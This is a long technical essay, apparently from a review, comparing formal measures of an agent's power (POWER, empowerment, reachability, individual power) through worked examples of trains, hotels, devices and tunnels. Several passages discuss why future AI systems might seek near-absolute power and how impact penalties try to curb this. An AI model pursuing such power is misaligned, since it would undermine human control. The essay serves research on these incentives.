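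In this example, the average seems closer to what we mean by power. The trade-school student can do nearly everything the college student can, and also has a third career available. But averaging requires us to compare how much different goals gain, and doubling the rewards for one goal doubles its influence on the result. Counting how many goals favour each option avoids such comparisons, but it treats a tiny advantage like a large one.

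TurnTrout concludes that agents do not always head for the states with the most power, because some of those states are too far out of their way. An earlier version of Turner and colleagues' paper gives an example in which an agent can either enter a dead end immediately or take a longer path to a choice between two final states. If the agent discounts future rewards heavily and high rewards are more likely than low ones, entering the dead end is optimal more often than taking the longer path.

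### Relabelling the option set

Tarsney also counts how many goals favour each situation, but without a Markov decision process. He imagines a "random agent" whose utilities come from an unknown probability distribution. He assumes that the distribution is symmetric, so swapping the utilities of two outcomes never changes the probability. He also assumes that every region of possible utilities has nonzero probability and that complete indifference has probability zero. The utilities need not be uniformly distributed or independent of one another.

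A ranking of situations is a weak guide to choice if a random agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked of two situations. It is a strict guide if the agent is more likely to choose the situation that ranks strictly higher. Each condition must hold for every distribution that meets the three assumptions. Inclusion, which ranks situations by whether one's option set contains the other's, meets both conditions but leaves many pairs unranked, such as a train to one town and two trains to two other towns.

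Tarsney extends plain inclusion by allowing outcomes to be relabelled. Under "permuted inclusion", a situation ranks at least as high as another if its option set contains the other's after some permutation of the outcomes. A choice of two trains now ranks above having only one, wherever the trains go. If every outcome is certain, permuted inclusion is the same as counting options. With four towns, it orders all 105 pairs of non-empty sets, while plain inclusion orders 50. But it has the same main fault as counting, since it ranks a choice between a blue car and a red car level with a choice between a train and a red car.

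Tarsney proves that an agent is at least as likely to choose the situation that permuted inclusion ranks higher, but not always more likely. His counterexample has three outcomes. In the first situation, the agent gets them with probabilities (1/2, 1/3, 1/6) and has no choice. In the second, it can choose between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping the first two outcomes turns the first situation's only lottery into one of the second's two, so the second situation ranks strictly higher. But the third outcome has probability 1/6 in every lottery, so the agent's choice of situation depends only on which of the first two outcomes it prefers. By symmetry, it is equally likely to choose either situation.

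POWER does separate the two situations. An agent that prefers the second outcome gains twice as much from choosing correctly as one that prefers the first. With uniformly distributed rewards, POWER is about 0.528 in the situation with a choice and 0.5 in the other.

"Permuted interiority" is a stricter condition that requires the relabelled set to lie in the interior of the larger one. Tarsney proves that this relation is a strict guide. Suppose one situation gives three outcomes probabilities of (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), and the agent can't change them. The other starts from (0.2, 0.6, 0.2), and the agent can move up to 0.05 of probability from any outcome to any other. Without that control, agents would split evenly between the situations, depending on which of the first two outcomes they prefer. With it, agents that are indifferent between those outcomes, or only slightly prefer the first, also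 choose the second situation. If the utilities are independent and uniform, about 54 per cent of agents choose it. An agent that wants only the first outcome still chooses the first situation, because the second gives that outcome a probability of at most 0.25 instead of 0.6.

Tarsney notes that somewhat broader relations can also be strict guides. The comparison of trains and ferries seems to be an example. Suppose the two trains go to the towns on one ferry's route, and the other ferry serves two different towns. Neither option set contains a relabelled copy of the other. Given any four different utilities, there are six equally likely ways to choose which two belong to the towns with trains. In three of them, the trains serve the best town, so they are better than the ferries. In one, the trains serve the two worst towns, and the ferries are better. In the other two, the trains serve the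 second-best town and one of the two worst, and either can be better. The trains are therefore better at least half the time, and more than half if every region of utilities has some probability. So Heitzig and Potham's preference for reliable outcomes fits most goals in this case.

### Why no complete ranking works

Tarsney's Proposition 5 shows that we cannot extend this approach to every pair of situations. If there are at least three outcomes, no complete ranking is a guide to choice under all the permitted distributions.

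The proof compares two devices that act on three outcomes. Device E lets the agent eliminate any one outcome, leaving the other two with probability 1/2 each. Device B lets the agent raise any one outcome to probability 3/5, leaving the other two with 1/5 each. Both devices treat the outcomes alike, so relabelling the outcomes makes no difference.

An agent that is easy to please values two outcomes at 1 and the third at 0. With E it can eliminate the bad outcome and get an expected utility of 1, but with B it gets $3/5 + 1/5 = 4/5$. An agent that is hard to please values one outcome at 1 and the other two at 0. It gets 1/2 with E and 3/5 with B.

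| Agent's utilities | Device E | Device B |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0 (easy to please) | 1 | 4/5 |
| 1, 0, 0 (hard to please) | 1/2 | 3/5 |

If all agents are easy to please, with the bad outcome equally likely to be any of the three, they all choose E, but if all are hard to please, they all choose B. Both distributions rule out most utility functions, and Tarsney's second assumption forbids this. But we can give the excluded functions a total probability of, say, 1 per cent without changing what nearly all agents choose.

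A complete ranking must put E first, put B first or rank them equally. Putting E first fails when nearly all agents are hard to please, and putting B first fails when nearly all are easy to please. Ranking them equally fails in both cases, because it requires agents to be equally likely to choose either device. The same example shows that Turner and colleagues' ranking cannot be completed either. Each of the two distributions is symmetric, so it is the only one counted in its vote, and the two votes have opposite results.

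The comparison depends on how good the second-best outcome is. If the worst outcome has utility 0, the best 1 and the second-best $m$, then E is worth $(1+m)/2$ and B is worth $(3+m)/5$, so E is better exactly when $m$ is greater than 1/3. With independent uniform utilities, $m$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so two thirds of agents choose E. No symmetry between outcomes determines where $m$ usually lies.

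A numerical measure ranks the two devices anyway. For POWER, assume again that the agent keeps whatever outcome it gets.

| Measure | Device E | Device B |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment (bits) | 0.585 | 0.214 |
| POWER, independent uniform rewards | 0.625 | 0.600 |
| Best chance of a set of outcomes, averaged over all sets | 0.688 | 0.650 |
| Sum of the best chances of single outcomes | 1.5 | 1.8 |

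Empowerment is higher for E because E's results are less random. Whichever option the agent picks, 1 bit of uncertainty remains with E and about 1.37 bits remain with B, out of a possible $\log_2 3 \approx 1.585$. POWER is also higher for E. The expected rewards, from highest to lowest, are 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4, so E yields the average of the top two, 0.625, and B yields $(3 \times 3/4 + 1/2 + 1/4)/5 = 0.6$. Summed reachability is higher for B because, as with the prize wheels, it doesn't measure the ability to avoid an outcome. Individual power is also higher for B if the three outcomes are the goals.

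The POWER ranking of E and B can reverse even when the distribution over goals remains symmetric. Suppose each outcome is independently worth 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. POWER is then higher for E if $p$ is above 1/3 and higher for B if it is below. If we count the agents that prefer each option instead of averaging, the ranking reverses at $p = 1/2$. So when $p$ is between 1/3 and 1/2, E has higher POWER, but most agents with a preference choose B.

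A supporter of one of these measures could reply that power need not predict choice. They might hold, for example, that the power to avoid a bad outcome is less important than the power to secure a good one, whatever people want. Tarsney's theorem allows this. He concludes that any notion of power derived from first principles will either leave some pairs unranked or fail to predict what agents choose. But anyone who uses a complete measure needs a separate argument for its ranking of E and B, because not knowing the agent's goals doesn't justify that ranking.

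### Near-absolute power

Tarsney argues that the gaps in the ranking matter less at the top. An agent with absolute power can bring about any outcome with certainty. Its option set contains every lottery, so no other option set would serve any goal better. Absolute power ranks strictly above every smaller option set, including E, by inclusion and permuted inclusion. It does not rank above E by interiority, because an agent that is easy to please gets a utility of 1 from either.

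Real agents could at best come close to absolute power. Tarsney points out that small changes in the available lotteries cause only small changes in expected utility, so nearly absolute power should be nearly as attractive. Suppose a third device delivers the chosen outcome with probability 0.95 and each of the others with probability 0.025. It is better than B for every agent that is not indifferent, but it is not better than E for every agent. An agent that is easy to please gets an expected utility of 0.975 from it and 1 from E, whereas an agent that is hard to please gains 0.45 by choosing it over E. If utilities are independent and uniformly distributed, about 95 per cent of agents prefer it to E.

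Tarsney applies this to future AI systems. If such a system has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, he expects that power to be attractive for most goals, unless pursuing it would require very large sacrifices or the alternatives are already very good. In a world of many competing agents, where nobody can get close to absolute power and pursuing it means giving up things like a quiet private life, he thinks the ranking may be of relatively little use for predicting what those systems will do.

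## How the description of states changes measured power

All of these comparisons start from a list of outcomes, which can describe the same world in more or less detail. A model might have one state for "in the capital" or a separate state for every street. It seems natural to require that this choice not affect who has more power. In 2018, Turner included a version of this in a list of requirements for impact measures, which are penalties meant to stop an AI system from changing the world more than necessary for its task. Under Turner's version, the same actions with the same effects should receive roughly the same score, however the system represents the world. Turner later stopped endorsing the list as a way to grade impact measures.

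### Splits by chance and splits by choice

A traveller can take a train to the coast or the capital, and then stays there for good. The capital has one hotel with $m$ rooms. A coarse model has one state for being in the capital, while a finer model has one state per room. If the hotel assigns rooms at random, dividing the capital into rooms is a chance split. The finer model lists more outcomes but gives the traveller no more control. If guests pick their own rooms, it is a controlled split, and the coarse model left out a choice the traveller had.

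The table assumes that every state in the finer model, including each room, has its own independent, uniformly distributed reward.

| Rooms ($m$) | Possible states | Empowerment, by lot (bits) | Empowerment, own choice (bits) | POWER, by lot | POWER, own choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 1.58 | 0.646 | 0.750 |
| 10 | 11 | 1 | 3.46 | 0.629 | 0.917 |
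| 100 | 101 | 1 | 6.66 | 0.625 | 0.990 |

If guests choose their rooms, the traveller has $m+1$ sure outcomes, so empowerment is $\log_2(m+1)$ and POWER is $(m+1)/(m+2)$. If the hotel draws lots, going to the capital is worth the average of $m$ rewards. When that average is $x$, the better of the coast and the capital is worth $(1+x^2)/2$ on average. The expected value of $x^2$ is $1/4 + 1/(12m)$, which gives

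$$\mathrm{POWER} = \frac{5}{8} + \frac{1}{24m}.$$

With many rooms, the average settles at 1/2. The traveller then chooses between the coast and a sure 1/2, which is worth 5/8.

This fall is enough to reverse a ranking. Suppose a second traveller can also choose between two towns, but the ticket machine issues the wrong ticket one time in ten, so that traveller's POWER is about 0.633. The first traveller, whose trains are reliable, has more POWER than this in the coarse model (0.667) but less once we list ten randomly assigned rooms (0.629), even though neither traveller's situation has changed. The first traveller's empowerment is higher in both models, at 1 bit against about 0.53.

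Splitting a state into several that are reached by chance can also reverse rankings based on counting relabelled goals. When a person wanted to be in exactly one place, two goals favoured the port with a ship to one city and one favoured the island village. Now suppose the village assigns each newcomer to one of ten houses by lot, and we list the houses separately. Each of the ten goals of living in a particular house favours the village, since a newcomer there has a one-in-ten chance of achieving it and a port resident has none. Ten goals now favour the village, and two still favour the port.

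A controlled split can reverse the ranking given by every measure in the table. A traveller who can take trains to three ordinary towns ranks above one who can reach only the coast and the capital. If we count the capital's ten rooms as separate outcomes, the second traveller has eleven outcomes to the first's three and ranks higher. This change may be correct, because choosing a room is a real ability. A measure that ignored all controlled splits could never credit anyone with a choice that the first model omitted. Requiring measures to ignore these splits also conflicts with the combination of neutrality and strict monotonicity. The requirement is more convincing for chance splits.

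Uneven detail causes these reversals. If every town has ten rooms and guests choose among them, the traveller with three trains has 30 outcomes and the one with two trains has 20, so the order stays the same. It also stays the same if every hotel assigns rooms by lot, but the differences in POWER shrink. With 100 randomly assigned rooms in each of two towns, POWER is about 0.516, barely above the 0.5 of someone with no choice. When someone compares a closely studied workplace with a roughly sketched one, the extra detail will probably affect the result.

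### Why the measures respond differently

For empowerment, we can separate the contribution of the extra detail. Let $A$ be the traveller's action, $T$ the town and $S$ the full state, including the room. Then

$$I(A;S) = I(A;T) + I(A;S \mid T).$$

The last term is the information we gain about the action from the room once we know the town. It is zero if the hotel assigns rooms by lot and can be positive if guests choose. It is never negative, so merging states never raises empowerment. This is an instance of the data-processing inequality, the theorem that processing a signal cannot add information about its source. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that empowerment over whole paths is at least as high as empowerment over end states, because a path includes its end state. In the hall with seven switches, merging all paths with the same end state reduced the score from 9 bits to 6.

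*Prediction and Empowerment* (2026) identifies when such a loss occurs in a world without chance. An agent can bring about as much in its observations as in the world only if its sensors distinguish all the end states used by the best pattern of choices. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (2026) considers states with one feature that actions can change and another that they cannot. In its four-state example, the same actions remain at the extremes of what the agent can bring about when the uncontrollable feature changes. A representation learned from empowerment can therefore omit that feature, much as empowerment does not count the room lottery.

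POWER changes because of how we assign rewards to the new states. If every room inherits the capital's old reward, POWER stays at 2/3 for both kinds of split. Drawing a new reward for each room treats each one as something a person might separately want, and it raises the upper bound on POWER. Turner and colleagues prove that POWER cannot exceed the expected highest reward among all states, which is $n/(n+1)$ for $n$ independent uniform rewards.

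An intermediate assumption is that all ten rooms have the same reward with probability 0.9 and independent rewards otherwise. POWER is then about 0.663 if the hotel draws lots and 0.692 if guests choose, both close to the original 0.667. As with the two cars, the goal distribution determines how much near-duplicates add to POWER.

The split affects individual power in the same way as recording the weather on arrival did. Individual power stays at 1 bit if "being in the capital" remains a single goal, but falls to $\log_2(1+1/m)$ at $\zeta = 2$ if each room becomes a separate goal and the hotel draws lots. Heitzig and Potham considered using axioms about model refinement to help determine their formula for capability, but decided that these would need complicated extra notation and chose the simplest workable formula instead.

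For reachability, the effect depends on whether we count the possible states, add up the best chances of reaching them, or average those chances. With randomly assigned rooms, the number of possible states rises to $m+1$. The sum of the best chances stays at 2, because the coast contributes 1 and each of the $m$ rooms contributes $1/m$, so the average falls to $2/(m+1)$. The average also falls if a model lists states the agent can never reach, such as rooms in a hotel that is closed to the public. Individual power avoids this because it adds up capabilities, and an unreachable goal adds nothing.

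Krakovna and colleagues' penalty averages lost reachability over all states. Suppose a robot may break a vase, and the model has only two states, intact and broken. Breaking the vase makes one of the two unreachable, so the penalty is 0.5 (ignoring delay). If we replace the broken state with 99 equally likely patterns of fragments, breaking the vase rules out the intact state and 98 patterns that each had a chance of 1/99. The penalty falls to $(1 + 98/99)/100$, or about 0.02.

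A designer could compensate by multiplying the penalty by a larger constant, and Krakovna and colleagues tuned this constant separately for each of their test environments. That works for a single vase, but a constant chosen for one description may be far too small for another. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, perhaps with weights learned from human feedback, or averaging over a set of representative states, but both approaches require a judgement about which states matter.

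### What the agent can sense

Empowerment also depends on the agent's sensors, since it counts only effects that the agent can perceive. What the agent can perceive before acting matters too. Suppose a lamp has two buttons, one for on and one for off, and their functions swap at random each morning. Someone who can see that day's wiring has 1 bit of empowerment. Without that information, each button is equally likely to turn the lamp on or off, so empowerment is zero.

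Salge and colleagues report that, in general, an agent that knows the exact state of the world has at least as much average empowerment as one that knows only a rough context, which in turn has at least as much as one that knows neither. They also define an optimal context as the least detailed one that loses no empowerment. For the lamp, this context records only today's wiring.

Some researchers want a measure to depend on the agent's body in this way. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* requires a measure of motivation to work for many combinations of sensors and limbs without outside tuning, and to reflect the differences between them, so that an animal's motivations adapt if it goes blind. This dependence on the body is awkward for comparing power, as with the patient who can make a neuron fire without perceiving it. If a blind person and a sighted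 person have identical light switches and can detect the light only by sight, only the sighted person has any empowerment.

The choice of sensor can also affect what an agent does to increase its empowerment. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) describes the sensor as a matrix that selects the parts of the future state the agent seeks to control. The paper simulates a flock of 125 agents that tend to align with their neighbours and can control how they turn. The sensor recorded only each agent's own heading. When the agents did not seek empowerment, the flock settled on a common direction and average empowerment fell. When each agent maximised its own empowerment, the flock formed two streams moving in opposite directions.

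Shah and colleagues contrast this with a 2019 model by Henry Charlesworth and Matthew Turner, in which agents maximise the number of distinct views they could reach. Those agents formed a cohesive flock with a shared direction. Shah and colleagues say the choice of sensor matters, but the models also differ in their actions and calculations, so comparing them does not isolate the sensor's effect. Shah and colleagues expect other sensors to produce different patterns in their own flock but did not test this.

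### When merging overstates what an agent can achieve

Merging outcomes can hide an agent's abilities, and merging the causes of a signal can make the agent seem more capable than it is. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* (Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2017) studies agents that must act on only a noisy signal about the state of the world. It compares signals by the Blackwell order, which ranks one signal at least as high as another if the first is at least as useful for every decision. This holds exactly when adding noise to the higher-ranked signal can produce the lower-ranked one. Merging several readings of a signal therefore never makes it more useful.

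Their numerical example shows that merging the states behind the signal can have the opposite effect. In medical terms, suppose a patient has one of three conditions, and a doctor sees a test result and then can either prescribe a drug or operate.

| Condition | Probability | Cure | Test is positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreatable | 3/8 | None | Never |
| Drug-treatable | 3/8 | Drug | 2/3 of the time |
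| Surgical | 1/4 | Surgery | Always |

The doctor does best by prescribing the drug after a negative result and operating after a positive one, though prescribing the drug every time does equally well. This cures $3/8 \times 1/3 + 1/4 = 3/8$ of patients. A coarser model might merge the untreatable and drug-treatable conditions into a single category, "surgery won't help". On average, the test is positive for a third of patients in this category. If the model applies this average to everyone in the category, it predicts that the doctor will cure $3/8 \times 2/3 + 1/4 = 1/2$ of patients.

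The merged model contains no more information about the patient's condition than the original, and Rauh and colleagues prove that this holds for any such merger. Yet it gives a higher attainable utility for curing the patient. A coarse model therefore does not always give a safe lower bound on what an agent can achieve. The problem does not arise when agents can tell which state they are in without a signal, as the train traveller can and as the usual definition of POWER assumes. It matters for agents with imperfect information, which includes most people.

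### Merging states that behave alike

One proposed repair is to remove irrelevant detail before measuring power. Computer scientists call two states bisimilar if they have the same labels and each action leads from both, with the same probabilities, to bisimilar states. The labels are whatever facts or rewards the modeller attaches to the states. If the label is the town, all the hotel's rooms are bisimilar, and merging them restores the coarse model. In the hall with seven useless switches, labelling states by the person's location merges all 128 switch patterns. If one switch unlocked a door, its two positions would remain separate because they would let the person reach different places. The modeller therefore doesn't need to know in advance which switches matter.

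But the result depends on the labels. Without labels, the coast and the capital are bisimilar too, because nothing further happens in either place. Merging them leaves the traveller with one outcome and no power. If each room has its own label, nothing merges and the original problem remains. We can use bisimulation to find which details affect the things we have labelled, but only after we decide what to label.

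Merging bisimilar states is also fragile, because bisimilarity requires exact equality. Suppose each of ten rooms has a different, tiny chance of a fire that sends guests to the coast. No two rooms are then bisimilar, and POWER with fresh rewards drops from 0.667 to about 0.629. We could merge rooms that behave nearly alike, but we would have to choose how much difference to tolerate.

### Fixing the description or the goals

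Another option is to choose one level of detail and keep to it. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) requires researchers who compare the empowerment of physical systems to report the level of detail, or the model of sensor noise, and use the same one throughout. If the shared description records whether the light is on, the blind and sighted people in the earlier example have equal empowerment.

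We can also describe outcomes only by the goals they achieve, as *What Is Worth Representing?* (2026) does for an agent that edits its own model of a task. Ordinary empowerment counts every distinct version of the model, even versions that differ only in form and lead to identical behaviour. Ten such versions would give 3.3 bits. The paper instead records which goals each version lets the agent achieve, so these ten would count as one.

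Both approaches make comparisons consistent, but neither determines which description or list of goals is right. *Reversible changes* (Stuart_Armstrong, 2019) gives the example of a robot that can save time by kicking a bucket of water into a pool it has to cross. Whether the robot can undo this depends on how the water is described. If only the amount matters, the robot can refill the bucket from the pool. If somebody has carefully balanced the salts in the water for an industrial process, restoring it is difficult. If the water is the last bathwater of someone's late husband, other water can't replace it.

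Stuart_Armstrong concludes that any measure of reversibility or low impact needs some information about human preferences. This is a problem for Turner's 2018 list, which includes independence from both human values and representation. If a measure can't use information about which differences matter to people, it is hard to say which descriptions of the bucket are equivalent. Defining goals over the robot's observations instead of states of the world still leaves open which distinctions should count, since a robot with a salt sensor makes distinctions that a robot with only a camera does not.

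### Weighting goals by simplicity

Weighting goals by simplicity might avoid the need to ask anyone which goals matter. A goal that takes $L$ bits to describe would get a weight of $2^{-L}$. If the capital has $m$ rooms, picking out one of them takes about $\log_2 m$ more bits than naming the capital, so the goal of being in that room gets about $1/m$ of the weight of the goal of being in the capital. Together, the room goals count for about as much as that one goal, however many rooms there are.

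This limits the effect of both splits. If "being on the coast" and "being in the capital" each have a weight of 1, the traveller's weighted chances of attaining each goal add up to 3 when guests choose their rooms and $2 + 1/m$ when the hotel draws lots. Being able to choose a room still raises the total, but that total is 3 whether there are ten rooms or a thousand.

However, the weights depend on the language used to describe the goals. In a language with a word for each room but none for the capital, "being in room 7" is short, while "being in the capital" may require a list of all its rooms. Translating between two general-purpose programming languages changes the length of any description by at most a fixed number of bits, which is some reassurance when descriptions are very long. But a difference of ten bits changes a goal's weight by a factor of about a thousand, which can easily reverse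 a comparison between two small situations like these.

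## How horizon and discount rate reverse rankings

A measure of power also needs a time scale. Empowerment uses a horizon, the number of steps after which we look at the results, while POWER, reachability and individual power use a discount rate. It seems reasonable to require that an arbitrary choice of time scale should not decide which of two situations gives more power. Turner and colleagues criticise empowerment because its horizon is arbitrary and does not account for how much the agent discounts the future.

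The opposite view is that power is always relative to a time horizon. An heir who can't touch her fortune until she is 40 has little power this year but a great deal over her lifetime, and both statements are correct. Heitzig and Potham come close to this view. They discount capabilities because goals can become irrelevant over time, and they leave the rate open, noting that a smaller value gives more weight to goals people can attain soon.

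### Near and Far

A traveller in a village called Near can take either of two roads, each leading in one step to a different town. The only road from a village called Far enters a tunnel. The traveller spends one step in the tunnel and then picks one of five towns. Nobody can wait, turn back or leave a town, and nothing happens by chance.

If all rewards are independent and uniform, Near has POWER of 2/3, the expected value of the better of two towns, at every discount rate. At Far, the first step has weight $1-\gamma$ and earns the tunnel's reward, which is 1/2 on average. All later steps together have weight $\gamma$ and earn the best of five rewards, which is 5/6 on average. So

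$$\mathrm{POWER}(\text{Far}) = (1-\gamma)\cdot\frac12 + \gamma\cdot\frac56 = \frac12 + \frac{\gamma}{3}.$$

Far has less POWER than Near when $\gamma$ is below 1/2 and more when it is above. If the tunnel takes $d$ steps, $\gamma^d$ replaces $\gamma$ in this formula, and the ranking reverses where $\gamma^d = 1/2$. For a ten-step tunnel, $\gamma$ is then about 0.93. If we read $\gamma$ as the probability that the journey continues after each step, the ranking reverses where the traveller has an even chance of getting out of the tunnel.

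Adding more towns at the end of the tunnel does not remove the reversal. Even with an unlimited number, POWER at Far would be only $1/2 + \gamma/2$, which is below Near's 2/3 whenever $\gamma$ is below 1/3. The value of $\gamma$ at which Far overtakes Near also depends on the tunnel's reward. If that reward is always zero, Far has POWER of $5\gamma/6$ and overtakes Near only at $\gamma = 0.8$.

The other measures' rankings reverse as well. One-step empowerment is 1 bit at Near and 0 at Far, where the traveller can only end up in the tunnel. Two-step empowerment is 1 bit at Near and $\log_2 5 \approx 2.32$ bits at Far. Summed reachability, leaving out the starting village, is $2\gamma$ at Near and $\gamma + 5\gamma^2$ at Far, so Far ranks higher when $\gamma$ is above $1/5$. For individual power, we take the seven towns as the goals. The sum inside the logarithm is $2\gamma^\zeta$ at Near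 and $5\gamma^{2\zeta}$ at Far, so with $\zeta = 2$, Far ranks higher when $\gamma$ is above about 0.63.

| Measure | Far ranks higher, one-step tunnel | Far ranks higher, ten-step tunnel |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | horizon of 2 or more | horizon of 11 or more |
| POWER | $\gamma$ above 0.50 | $\gamma$ above 0.93 |
| Summed reachability | $\gamma$ above 0.20 | $\gamma$ above 0.50 |
| Individual power, $\zeta = 2$ | $\gamma$ above 0.63 | $\gamma$ above 0.96 |

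The measures can rank Near and Far differently even at the same discount rate. With a ten-step tunnel and $\gamma = 0.9$, Near scores higher on POWER and individual power, while Far scores higher on summed reachability. Summed reachability counts every stretch of tunnel as a place the traveller can reach. If we counted only towns, its turning points would be 0.40 and 0.91.

The effect of a discount rate also depends on how long a step is. Suppose each step takes a day and we add up the reachability of the towns alone. At $\gamma = 0.9$, Near scores 1.8 and Far scores 4.05. If we divide each day into ten steps but keep $\gamma$ at 0.9 per step, the scores become 0.70 and 0.61, and Near leads. We can avoid this reversal by converting the rate, since 0.9 per day is about 0.99 per tenth of a day. But if we pick 0.9 per step because it is a common value, the ranking depends on the step length.

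### Lengthening the horizon

How well empowerment distinguishes between states depends on the horizon, and a long enough horizon can make all states equal. In the ten-by-ten maze that Klyubin and colleagues used, one-step empowerment depends only on the walls next to the agent, so it is the same in the middle of a locked room three squares wide as in an open field. Five-step empowerment distinguishes the squares better, ranging from 3.46 bits where the agent can reach 11 squares to 5.52 bits where it can reach 46. With a horizon of 100 steps, the agent can get from any square to any other, so every square has the same empowerment, $\log_2 100 \approx 6.64$ bits. Salge and colleagues call this problem the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", because an agent that can do everything from everywhere has no reason to prefer one place to another.

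Empowerment may also have no limit as the horizon grows. An appendix by Turner and colleagues includes an environment in which it depends on whether the horizon is odd or even. The same happens on a bus network where passengers can go from a depot to either of two towns, and the only bus from each town goes back to the depot. After an odd number of steps, a passenger who started at the depot is in a town of their choice, which gives 1 bit. After an even number, they are back at the depot whatever they chose, which gives 0 bits. For a passenger who starts in one of the towns, these values are swapped. The ranking of the depot and the towns therefore reverses with each step added to the horizon.

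If we instead count whole paths, and allow only policies that always take the same action in the same state, the depot scores 1 bit at every horizon and each town scores 1 bit from the second step on. This removes the alternation, but Near and Far score the same as before, so their ranking still reverses.

POWER does not alternate. With uniform rewards, it is

$$\frac{2/3 + \gamma/2}{1+\gamma} \ \text{ at the depot and } \ \frac{1/2 + 2\gamma/3}{1+\gamma} \ \text{ in either town.}$$

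The depot ranks higher at every discount rate below 1, and both values approach 7/12 as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Turner and colleagues prove more generally that if an agent can move with certainty from either of two states to the other in one step, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, their POWER differs by at most $1-\gamma$.

They also prove that POWER is continuous in the discount rate $\gamma$ all the way up to 1, so a small change in $\gamma$ can cause only a small change in POWER. For any one policy, the discounted value per step is a ratio of two polynomials in $\gamma$. The factor $1-\gamma$ cancels the only term that could make this ratio grow without limit, so its slope is bounded. A finite model has finitely many policies of the kind we need to consider, so one bound covers them all. That bound still holds when we take the best policy for each goal and average over goals.

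Continuity prevents jumps in POWER, but rankings can still reverse. If one state has strictly more POWER than another at $\gamma = 1$, it also has more at all rates close enough to 1. How close depends on the environment. With a tunnel of 100 steps, Far overtakes Near only when $\gamma$ reaches about 0.993.

### Considering only the long run

We could avoid choosing a rate by always using the limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1, but Far would then have POWER of 5/6 and Near 2/3 however long the tunnel is. So a traveller with a million steps of tunnel ahead would count as having more power than one who can choose between two towns tomorrow.

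The limit also gives no weight to anything that happens before the long run, such as the stopovers on the way to a single terminus. If the model represents death as a single state that everyone eventually enters and nobody leaves, a prisoner has as much POWER in the limit as a president.

Reachability and individual power avoid this problem because they count goals attained along the way. Without discounting, five towns count for more than two whether or not the traveller eventually dies. But if the tunnel's stretches also count as places, a longer tunnel raises Far's total. Heitzig and Potham rule out the undiscounted case for individual power by requiring that a goal the person has not yet attained always counts for less than one already attained.

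### Using many rates

Another option is to report POWER as a curve over all discount rates. Near's curve is flat at 2/3, and Far's is a straight line from 1/2 to 5/6. Someone with a particular deadline can read off the relevant part. This is probably the most informative option, but it doesn't determine which village gives more power overall.

Averaging the curve brings back the arbitrary choice, because the result depends on how we weight the values of $\gamma$. If we give equal weight to every $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, Far averages exactly 2/3 and ties with Near. The expected journey length is $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps if $\gamma$ is the probability of continuing. If we instead give equal weight to every expected length between 1 and 10 steps, Far averages about 0.75 and ranks above Near.

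We could also accept a ranking only if it holds at every discount rate. Some rankings pass this test. Near, for example, has less POWER at every rate than a crossroads with three roads. If Far also had direct roads to two more towns, it would have at least as much POWER as Near at every rate, and by Turner and colleagues' Proposition 6.6 this would also hold for most goal distributions. Without those roads, Near is ahead when $\gamma$ is small enough, however many towns are beyond the tunnel. We could instead require a ranking to hold only over a limited range of rates. With the one-step tunnel, all the discounted measures in the table rank Far above Near when $\gamma$ is above about 0.63, so if we have good reason to ignore lower rates, we don't need to choose an exact one.

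Fixing one rate by convention is less of a solution than it looks, because a change of goals can have the same effect as a change of rate. Turner and colleagues show that for any goal $R$ at rate $\gamma$, there is another goal $R'$ that gives the same best policies and the same values at a different rate $\gamma'$:

$$R'(s) = V^*_R(s) - \gamma' \max_a \mathbb{E}\left[V^*_R(s')\right],$$

where $V^*_R$ is the attainable utility at the original rate and $s'$ is the next state. To see this at Far, suppose we want to reproduce the result for $\gamma = 0.9$ at a rate of 0.1. After rescaling, the towns keep their old rewards. The tunnel's new reward is one ninth of its old reward plus eight ninths of the best town's reward. POWER at Far is then 0.8 at the new rate, just as it was at 0.9, and Near still has 2/3. An impatient traveller who enjoys the tunnel because of where it leads is in the same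 position as a patient one who cares only about arriving. Anyone who fixes the rate still has to defend the goal distribution that goes with it.

If the discount rate expresses the agent's own impatience, a traveller at Far who becomes less patient loses POWER while keeping the same options. This conflicts with Braham and Holler's view that a person's power should not depend on their preferences. There is no conflict if the rate represents an outside fact, such as the chance that the road will close.

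### Delaying everything equally

Heitzig and Potham adopt a narrower requirement, delay invariance, which also helps determine their formula for individual power. If one situation gives less power than another, it must still give less after we multiply every capability in both situations by the same factor between 0 and 1. Delaying both situations equally scales their capabilities in this way.

Suppose snow closes the roads out of both villages for one step. For individual power, this delay multiplies every capability by $\gamma$, so both scores fall by the same $\zeta \log_2 (1/\gamma)$ bits and their order can't change. With $\zeta = 2$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, Near falls from 0.70 bits to 0.39 and Far from 1.71 to 1.41. POWER with independent uniform rewards also keeps its order, since a one-step wait turns a score of $x$ into $(1-\gamma)/2 + \gamma x$ in both villages.

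Empowerment with a fixed horizon can fail this test. With a horizon of two steps, Far has 2.32 bits of empowerment before the snow and Near has 1. After the snow, the traveller from Near can still reach either of two towns by the second step, but the traveller from Far can only be in the tunnel. Near now has 1 bit and Far has 0, so the ranking has reversed even though the snow delayed both travellers equally.

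Heitzig and Potham impose similar conditions when they combine power across people, over time and across uncertain futures. An equal delay then lowers the scores of all the AI system's possible actions by the same amount and does not change the odds that the system chooses each one. They argue that this discourages the system from disempowering people even in the far future.

Delay invariance does not prevent the original reversal, because the tunnel delays only Far's towns. With $\zeta = 2$, the scores are

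$$I(\text{Near}) = 1 + 2\log_2\gamma, \qquad I(\text{Far}) = \log_2 5 + 4\log_2\gamma.$$

Since $\log_2\gamma$ is negative, lowering $\gamma$ reduces Far's power by twice as many bits as Near's. Far leads by about 1 bit at $\gamma = 0.9$, and Near leads by about 0.68 bits at $\gamma = 0.5$. Individual power satisfies delay invariance at both values of $\gamma$, because the axiom covers only adding an equal wait to both situations, not adding a wait to just one.

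## Ideal planners and limited agents

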